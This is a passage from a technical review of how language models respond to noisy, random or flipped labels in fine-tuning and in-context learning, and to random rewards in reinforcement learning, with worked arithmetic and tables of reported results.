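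| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −15.8 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | −3.7 | −12.8 | −36.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 7B | 94.1 | −2.5 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.5 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Question answering | Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | −7.1 | −16.1 | −18.3 |
| Question answering | Llama-2 7B | 85.7 | −6.7 | −33.5 | −11.8 |
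| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | −1.3 | −2.6 | −3.2 |
| Translation | Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | −1.3 | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Translation | Llama-2 7B | 52.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The results roughly fit the arithmetic. Sentiment has only two labels, so 40% errors are close to the limit, and Qwen2 drops to 57.7%. In translation, the wrong sentences are spread over a huge number of possible outputs, and the two larger models lose little. GPT-2 loses more than half its translation score, but it could hardly translate even without errors. Some results are erratic, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, Llama-2 does much worse at question answering with 30% errors than with 40%, and its sentiment accuracy is higher with 30% errors than with none.

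Translation models may be robust to wrong labels because unrelated sentences have little in common for a model to learn. This explanation is more natural than treating the robustness as suspicious, as Sen and Saffari's reasoning about SQuAD would require.

### Shortcut and task weaken together

Averaging explains how a model can survive noise without a shortcut, but a model with a shortcut would survive it too. With two labels this is easy to show. Code the labels as +1 and −1 and flip each one with probability *p*. If the true label is *y*, the average noisy label is

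(1 − p) × y + p × (−y) = (1 − 2p)y.

Every feature's covariance with the label therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2*p*. If the two labels are equally common, every correlation shrinks by that factor too. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) uses this to prove that a classifier based on the difference between the class averages makes the same decisions at any flip rate below 50%, provided it learns from the full distribution.

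In the eight NLI pairs from the discussion of within-group shuffling, the word "not" matched 75% of the labels and the true relation between the sentences matched all of them. In a large dataset with the same proportions, random flips would have this effect:

| Labels flipped, % | Factor 1 − 2p | "Not" shortcut matches, % | True relation matches, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 65 | 80 |
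| 40 | 0.2 | 55 | 60 |
| 45 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 55 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

As the share of wrong labels rises, the true relation's advantage over chance stays twice the shortcut's, until both disappear at 50%. Noise below that level doesn't change the relative advantage of either rule, so a model's ability to learn from noisy labels doesn't show which rule it uses.

With more than two labels, redrawing a share *r* of them multiplies every association by 1 − *r*. The word "nobody" in SNLI has a z-statistic of about 68. If researchers redrew 90% of the labels, it would still be about 7, which is above Gardner and colleagues' threshold of 5. Both SNLI's artifacts and the evidence for the task itself would remain in such a test.

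Noise that affects only some of the examples, as in Sen and Saffari's experiment, changes the proportions and favors the shortcut. In that experiment, "never" remained a clue to "unanswerable".

### When noise makes a shortcut more attractive

Label noise can favor a shortcut when data is limited, even if the noise is spread evenly. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyzes a classifier with enough capacity to memorize whatever its rule gets wrong. How much capacity a solution uses then depends on how complex the rule is and how many exceptions it leaves to memorize.

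Take 1,000 examples with two labels, and a shortcut that is right for 900 of them. With clean labels, the shortcut leaves 100 exceptions and the intended rule none. Now flip 40% of the labels at random. The intended rule leaves 400 exceptions. The shortcut leaves 360 among the examples it used to get right and 60 among the others, or 420 in all. It now needs only 20 more exceptions than the intended rule, down from 100. In general, the difference is

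n(1 − γ)(1 − 2p),

where *n* is the number of examples and *γ* is the share that the shortcut gets right on clean labels. The intended rule is as complex as before, so if the shortcut is simpler, it may now be the cheaper solution overall. Ten times as much data would raise the difference from 20 to 200 and make the intended rule more attractive again.

Training a model on noisy labels to test for a shortcut can therefore cause it to learn one. A model might learn the task from clean labels and a shortcut from noisy ones. Its behavior after noisy training would then be weak evidence about the model trained on clean labels.

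In Qiao and Low's simulations, noise increased reliance on the misleading feature, and more data reduced the resulting errors. Their results on real images are harder to interpret. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. After normal training, accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4% when 10% of the labels were wrong. This fits the theory, but noise may reduce accuracy more in small groups for other reasons. Training methods designed to avoid misleading features resisted noise well on artificial data but had no consistent advantage on real data. Qiao and Low suspect that pretraining limits memorization in practice, and that the misleading feature isn't always the easier one to learn.

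Experiments on question answering give direct evidence that some shortcuts are easier to learn. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, made two versions of several thousand SQuAD examples. In the hard version, the model has to recognize a paraphrase to choose between, for example, two people named in the passage. The easy version leaves out the sentences that mention the other person, so the model can answer a "who" question by picking the only person named. BERT reached 90% F1 on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. In a separate test that blocked part of BERT's final layer, the model needed 96 units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones.

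Some shortcuts are easier to learn than others. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that when several shortcuts would work, models that select spans tend to rely on the position of the answer. Using random spans as answer labels would weaken that clue along with the others.

Sen and Saffari may thus be right that BERT answered many questions in a trivial way after training on 90% random answers. With few correct answers and little training time, a model is likely to learn that "who" means a person. But that would only describe BERT under those conditions. The same model had more opportunity to learn the harder rule when it trained on all 87,000 correct answers.

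To find out which rule a model uses, researchers have to separate the shortcut from the task in the test items, as Ravuru and Srivastava did by rewriting examples. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Another model changes only the shortcut, such as the gender in a short biography, when the classifier's task is to predict occupation. The average change in the classifier's prediction, measured in log-odds, indicates how strongly it relies on the shortcut.

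The test works only if researchers know which shortcut to look for and the rewrites change nothing else. They could run it on one model trained on clean labels and another trained on noisy ones to see whether the noise changed the rule the model learned.

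## Changing the labels of examples in a prompt

A large language model can often do a task after reading a few demonstrations, which are examples in its prompt that each pair an input with a label. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so researchers can run the label test by editing the prompt instead of training a new model each time.

The test also measures something slightly different in a prompt. In fine-tuning, the units of BERT's new output layer have no meaning until the model learns from the training labels which one stands for "positive", and it can't learn this if all the labels are random. In a prompt, the label is an ordinary word whose meaning the model learned in pretraining, so it may answer correctly even if every label in the demonstrations is useless.

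### What the model should answer

Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews, and the model must label a fifth: "A dull, endless sequel." The table shows four ways to label the first four reviews. The last two rows give the answer for the fifth review and, in brackets, the accuracy over many reviews if the model did this perfectly.

| | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
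| A warm, funny film. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| I left halfway through. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| The best acting of the year. | positive | positive | negative | bar |
| *Model that learns only from the examples* | negative (100%) | a guess (50%) | positive (0%) | foo (100%) |
| *Model that relies only on prior knowledge* | negative (100%) | negative (100%) | negative (100%) | a guess (50%) |

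Random labels seem to separate the two models, but a real model can combine both sources. Suppose it considers two rules, the normal one and the flipped one, and expects each demonstration to break the right rule with probability *ε*. If *c* demonstrations have correct labels and *w* have wrong ones, then

odds of the normal rule = prior odds × ((1 − ε)/ε)^(c − w).

With *ε* = 10%, each demonstration changes the odds by a factor of 9. Sixteen random labels are about half right, so *c* − *w* is close to zero and the odds barely move. A model that starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the normal rule will keep using it, even though it took every label into account. Flipped labels all move the odds away from the normal rule, so the same model would switch rules after seven of them. So good performance with random labels doesn't show that a model ignores labels.

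### Random labels barely hurt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each with both a direct method, which estimates the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which estimates the probability of the text given each label. They counted the combinations as 12 models and tested them on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but used only six of these for the two largest language models. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations.

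Nearly all of the models lost between 0 and 5 points when random labels replaced the correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models still did better with random labels than with no demonstrations.

In a further test with only wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. The difference may arise because making every label wrong in a two-label task flips the labels consistently, and a model can learn that pattern. Each multiple-choice question has its own options, so the wrong answers don't follow a rule.

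Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Using sentences from an unrelated source lowered the scores of GPT-J and some other models by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered those of the direct models by 5 to 16. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels worked about as well as none, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly provide the kind of text in the task, the possible answers and their format. They wrote that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the prompt, their findings suggest that language models don't learn new tasks from demonstrations.

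That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The tasks came from established benchmarks, and a model could have learned many of them, such as sentiment classification, in pretraining. Correct labels add little when a model already knows the task, and by the calculation above, random labels do little harm.

### How much depends on the setup

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) describes a similar experiment with somewhat different results. For 17 classification datasets, it fits a straight line to accuracy as a function of the percentage of correct labels. The slope, called sensitivity, was 0.309 in the paper's setup, so accuracy fell by about 31 points on average when the labels went from all correct to all wrong. In a two-label task, random labels are about half right, so the same line would predict a loss of about 15 points. These results use the direct method and accuracy, whereas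 the results from Min and colleagues that the paper compares them with use the channel method, F1 and only five datasets.

Their second measure compares the loss from random labels with the total benefit of demonstrations:

GLER = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score without demonstrations).

If a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 55% without demonstrations, the ratio is 10/25, or 0.4. The other 60% of the benefit doesn't depend on the labels being right. This 60% is calculated in the same way as retention, with the score without demonstrations in place of chance.

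Sensitivity varied widely between tasks, from slightly negative to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Part of the effect came from class imbalance. If most examples are harmless, making every label wrong also makes "hate" the most common answer in the prompt. Sensitivity on the unbalanced datasets fell when the researchers used equal numbers of each class, but it was still 0.308 for GPT-J.

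The least sensitive tasks were mostly ones the models could hardly do even with correct labels. A model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so including these tasks makes labels look less important than they are.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured confidence as well as accuracy, using as many demonstrations as fitted in the prompt. With random labels, the probability LLaMA-2 70B typically gave to the right answer fell to about 60% of its previous value on film reviews and 45% on news topics, while accuracy often changed much less. Random label errors have the same effect in fine-tuning.

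They suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect because they didn't measure probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models may have performed close to chance.

To rule out prior knowledge, two of the researchers collected private messages they had sent each other and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. Neither the messages nor the two writing styles could have been in the models' pretraining data. Every LLaMA-2 model did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that models can't learn a link between inputs and labels from a prompt.

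### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the demonstrations' labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed fully flipped demonstrations should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three-quarters of the time. The GPT-3 models fell no further than about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining.

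Another experiment replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which reduced accuracy slightly in large models and much more in small ones. On RTE, a two-label version of NLI, Google's PaLM scored close to chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, apparently made models better at learning from examples but also more reliant on the usual meanings of the labels. The tuned 8-billion-parameter PaLM did 9.6% better than the untuned one when the labels were "foo" and "bar". But when all the labels were flipped, no tuned PaLM fell below chance, while the accuracy of untuned models fell as low as 31%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the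 training included none.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeats the flipping experiment and finds the same pattern, but describes the larger models as more easily affected by noise. Whether that is a weakness depends on how many labels are flipped. A good learner should keep its accuracy when a quarter of the labels are flipped, but when all of them are, it should follow the flipped rule and therefore score poorly against the original labels.

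*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results by distinguishing task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the demonstrations. Task recognition works without correct labels, and it didn't improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning did. This would mean that Min and colleagues, who used 16 demonstrations and mostly smaller models, saw mainly task recognition.

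### Can small models flip their labels?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The flip is a permutation *φ* of the label names that swaps the two sentiment labels and, for NLI, turns entailment into neutral, neutral into contradiction, and contradiction into entailment. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, from which Krishna Kumar concludes that these models can't adopt flipped labels.

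But the rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that equal both the true label *y* and *φ*(*y*), which are never the same. Even a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would score zero. The share of answers that match *φ*(*y*) is more informative. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight demonstrations except in the third column.

| Dataset | Labels | No demonstrations, true answer | Correct labels, true answer | Flipped labels, true answer | Flipped labels, flipped answer |
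|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 2 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| SNLI | 3 | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On film reviews, the model gave the flipped answer about half the time. Its accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points, so it wasn't ignoring the labels, but it hadn't learned the flipped rule either. On QQP, demonstrations with only wrong labels raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. They must have helped in some way other than by showing correct labels, as Min and colleagues would expect.

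The model had not switched to the flipped labels after eight demonstrations, but the results don't show that it was unable to. On the sentiment tasks, the loss grew from 5–10 points with one demonstration to more than 40 with eight, and might have kept growing. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the flipped examples.

Other studies suggest that flipped labels are hard but not impossible to learn from a prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models predicted flipped labels better than chance but were less certain than with normal labels, and that this gap had stopped shrinking by the time the prompt was full. They concluded that demonstrations can't fully overcome pretraining. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model adopted flipped labels for financial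 news, but it needed many more demonstrations than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone worked badly on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and fine-tuning worked much better.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models with about a billion parameters improved on flipped tasks, where the flipped answer counted as correct, when given flipped demonstrations. A model that does the normal task well starts far below chance on that measure, so some of the improvement could come from no longer applying the normal rule, without learning the flipped one.

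### The same label on every demonstration

Random labels almost always include each answer at least once. With eight demonstrations and two labels, the chance that all eight are the same is 2/256, or 0.8%. Liu (2026) tested that case in *In-Context Fixation*. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six models with up to 8 billion parameters got at most 12% of the dogs right, compared with 51–86% when half the demonstrations had each label.

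The 12% accuracy covers only items whose right answer is missing from the demonstrations, so it doesn't mean that the models did worse than guessing on the whole task. A model that always answered "cat" would get 0% of the dogs and 100% of the cats right, or 50% overall. Qwen3-8B got none of the dogs right with eight "cat" labels, but 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog".

Varied labels didn't help if they were all nonsense. When Liu used "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as a sign that models retrieve an answer from the demonstrated list instead of inferring the task. But the models could also have inferred which answers were allowed, since a person who saw eight nonsense answers would probably give a nonsense answer too.

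In either case, the low score doesn't mean the model couldn't recognize a dog. Liu translated the intermediate states of Llama-3.2-1B into word predictions and found the right answer in the middle layers for nearly every item. Later layers replaced it with the label from the demonstrations.

### Measuring demonstrations and word meaning separately

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, estimated how much of a model's answer comes from the demonstrations and how much from the meaning of the label words. They used prompts with 12 demonstrations and two labels, such as "animal" and "food", and ran each prompt once with the usual labels and once with the labels swapped. For both versions they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the answer consistent with the demonstrations minus that of the other answer.

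With the usual labels, the demonstrations and the word meanings favor the same answer. With exchanged labels, they favor opposite ones. If *D* is the demonstrations' part of the margin and *M* is the part from meaning, the two margins are *D* + *M* and *D* − *M*, so

D = (usual margin + exchanged margin) / 2

M = (usual margin − exchanged margin) / 2.

The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

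| Parameters | "foo" and "bar" | Usual labels | Exchanged labels | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the demonstrated labels are exchanged, the smallest model's margin falls from 2.18 to about zero, because the two influences are equally strong and cancel out. If the model ignored the demonstrated labels, its margin would fall to −2.18. Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. At 8 billion parameters, the margin after the exchange is 1.05, so the exchanged label is almost three times as likely as the normal one. This explains why Wei and colleagues saw small models stay near chance and large ones flip their predictions. It also counts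 against their description of small models as ignoring flipped labels.

Calculating *D* and *M* from two margins doesn't prove that a model has two separate mechanisms. To test for these mechanisms, Gao and Gao moved internal signals between prompts that differed in a single sentence or label. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads store the class of each demonstration's sentence at the label that follows it. About ninety later heads compare the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. When the researchers switched off most other heads at the point where the model answers, *D* barely changed. Most of the influence of word meaning came from other parts of the network.

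Instruction tuning multiplied both parts by about 2.5, to 7.30 for *D* and 6.75 for *M*, and left them nearly balanced. The experiments cover only short sentences with two labels, and the size comparison covers one family of models, so the balance may differ for other tasks or model families.

### Labels against written definitions

Prompts for real annotation work often also include a written definition of each category. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed the definitions and the demonstrations independently in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They gave every definition the name of a different category, using three collections of political texts on protests, political violence and party platforms.

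Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions for only 3–13% of the texts and gave the original label for 21–56%. When the researchers added demonstrations with the original labels, the model's F1 under the new definitions was about 2%. When they relabeled the same demonstrations to match the new definitions, F1 rose to 49–70%.

In another test, they swapped just two labels in the demonstrations, "assassination" and "terrorism". Adding correct definitions raised F1 on the original categories only from 40.7% to 45.5%, compared with 77.4% when both the definitions and the demonstrations were correct.

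A model that follows relabeled demonstrations might be copying the labels of similar texts without inferring what the categories mean. The researchers picked the demonstrations most similar to each text, so just taking the most common label among them achieved 74–93% of Mistral's improvement from demonstrations on two of the three datasets.

### What indifference to labels can mean

A model whose score stays high when the labels in its prompt are random may already be able to do the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labels 90% of film reviews correctly without demonstrations, so it doesn't need them to learn what a positive review is. This ability is neither a shortcut in the benchmark nor a failure to understand the task.

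If the score was low to begin with and changing the labels barely affects it, the model may instead be getting nothing useful from the examples. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested six models that process sound. A single demonstration raised one model's share of correctly formatted answers from 60% to 99%, but demonstrations didn't reliably improve the models' performance on the tasks themselves. After shuffling the labels, the researchers concluded that the models use demonstrations mainly to identify the format and the possible answers.

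Flipped labels are more informative because a model that learns from them gives the opposite answers to one that relies on prior knowledge. But flipping doesn't distinguish a model that learned a shortcut from one that learned the task, since the features each uses predict the flipped labels as well as they predicted the original ones. If "not" predicted contradiction in the original examples, it predicts the label that replaces contradiction equally well.

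To separate all the possibilities, researchers could combine flipped demonstrations with test items on which the shortcut fails. Suppose the demonstrations exchange "entailment" and "contradiction". One test item has the premise "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis "The man is not sleeping", a true contradiction. The other has "A boy is sitting on the floor" and "The boy is not standing", which counts as entailment. Each kind of model gives a different pair of answers:

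| What the model does | "The man is not sleeping" | "The boy is not standing" |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the sentences, follows the flipped labels | entailment | contradiction |
| Looks for "not", follows the flipped labels | entailment | entailment |
| Compares the sentences, keeps the usual labels | contradiction | entailment |
| Looks for "not", keeps the usual labels | contradiction | contradiction |

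## Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a random label is a random reward, which a response earns by chance whether or not its answer is right. Unlike labels in a prompt, these rewards change the model's weights. Some models have improved greatly when trained this way. Researchers disagree about whether these models recalled memorized test answers or became better at using abilities they already had.

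### From checked answers to coin flips

Most open models that reason step by step have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual method, called GRPO:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. A checker, often a short program, compares each final answer with the right one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
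3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of four responses is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

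Researchers make the rewards random by replacing the checker with a coin flip. Training on a random label pushes the model to give a specific answer, usually a wrong one, but a random reward supplies no answer, so each update can only make the model's own responses more or less likely.

On average, the updates from coin-flip rewards cancel out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the basic update, because swapping heads and tails reverses every advantage and both outcomes are equally likely. But a single training run uses only one sequence of flips, so the model can still drift far from its starting point.

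### A gain of 21 points

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 tries | 27.1 |
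| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% as much improvement as correct ones. Changing the chance of a reward from 50% to 0.1%, 30% or 70% mainly affected how quickly performance improved. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

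The researchers looked for a habit that could explain the difference. Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math's responses contained Python code, which the model could not run. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or other faulty rewards, about 90% or more of responses contained code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, much of the training's effect on these models was to make them use code more often.

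The larger share of responses with code can't explain the whole gain. If both kinds of response had stayed as accurate as before, raising that share to 90% would have raised the score to 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6%. Even with code in every response, the score would have reached only 60.9%. The trained model scored about 70.8%, so at least one kind of response must have become more accurate.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat format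 sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format.

### Does clipping strengthen old habits?

Shao and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism in their first version. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that discourages large changes in a single update. With a typical setting, a reward stops pushing a word's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and a penalty stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%.

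Clipping upsets the balance between random rewards and penalties. When a word's probability is above the upper limit, only penalties still have an effect, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, only rewards do, so the average push is upward. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit, 20% higher, would be 102%, which is impossible, so the word never gets the downward push but can still get the upward one. A word at 50% has limits of 40% and 60% and can cross either. Over many updates, clipping could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

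In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated limits on this bias and concluded that it gives no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's responses less varied, which helps only if the favored responses are good.

Mao and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model can improve on random rewards without clipping. In an early set of 55 runs, no word's probability crossed the clipping limits in any of 27,500 updates, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and four responses per question gained more than 10 points. Clipping may still have contributed to Qwen's improvement.

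### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, so they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer version of LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

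This is stronger evidence of memorization than the contamination checks on MNLI and ANLI, which mostly found copies of the premises. But it doesn't establish that random rewards raised the score by bringing back memorized answers. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Because the answers often have many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse.

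They argue that if Qwen's general mathematical ability had caused the MATH-500 gains, random rewards should have worked on the new problems too. But the new problems also test a different skill. They require long calculations, while many MATH-500 problems require finding a method, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, support the same conclusion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

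In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of recall inside the trained Qwen model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. During training, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama, both rose. They concluded that Qwen became better at retrieving stored answers and worse at modeling language in general. The models were trained with incorrect rewards, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

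The researchers also restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that they had classed as leaked, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. In another test, they weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever a detector flagged a question as likely leaked. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that they had classed as leaked, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It flagged none of the 130 questions from LiveMathBench and AIME 2025.

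These results support recall as part of the explanation. But Yan and colleagues class a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include questions it had learned to solve. In the comparison with restored weights, the untrained model got 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions right, so it could answer many of them without the training. And about 85% of the 128 new right answers stayed right when the neurons were weakened.

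The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, where memorization is unlikely. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training improved the format of the answers or brought out abilities the model already had.

### A stronger model to begin with

Chen and colleagues reject contamination as a full explanation because they found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. The QwQ result is weaker evidence, since QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen and may have seen the same test problems. The Llama result is harder to explain by contamination because Llama could complete so few MATH-500 problems, but that result conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found for Llama. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

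Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate. On average, a coin flip rewards one wrong response if six of eight responses are right, and three if only two are right. However, the accurate model also has more right responses that go unrewarded, so the argument depends on how much each kind of mistake matters.

If this explanation is right, the results should depend on the responses and the rewards they happen to get. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two models on the same responses with the same rewards.

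### Same responses, same rewards

The two models are checkpoints (saved stages) of OLMo-2 7B. One is from the end of pretraining, and the other is from 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into mid-training, a later stage with a more selective mix of data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to new arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, using the same coin flips as rewards. They repeated this 16 times and tested the trained models on 200 other problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and average gains in percentage points.

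| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set. The rewarded wrong responses were the same for both checkpoints, so Mao and colleagues conclude that something in the model itself must matter too.

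The statistical support is limited. Only one of six comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, which used responses from the end of pretraining, the later checkpoint's score changed more, up or down. The tests didn't establish that the score improved more often.

The scoring method matters even more. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the made-up question. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. Training then lowered the earlier checkpoint's score to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the responses, and raised the later one's to 38.4% or 39.3%, still slightly below where the earlier one had started. Much of the later checkpoint's improvement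 may have been in how it presented answers.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure reachability, their term for what further training can get a model to do. Correct rewards can teach a model the task as well as bring out what it already knows, so ordinary training mixes the two effects. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks address a similar problem for small classifiers trained on a model's internal states.

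To show that random rewards carry no information about correctness, they consider two training runs with the same coin flips and the same random choices of words, but different answer keys. Training never consults the key. The first responses are therefore identical, as are the rewards and the updated weights, and the same holds at every later step. In the notation of information theory,

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

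where *R* is the reward, *C* is whether the response is correct, *X* is the question and *H* is the training so far. Once *H* and *X* are known, the reward tells nothing about correctness.

The proof covers only the reward. The model can still learn from the questions and from its own responses, so a gain doesn't prove that the model already had the finished ability before training. The researchers also chose some training settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, and such choices can introduce information about right answers.

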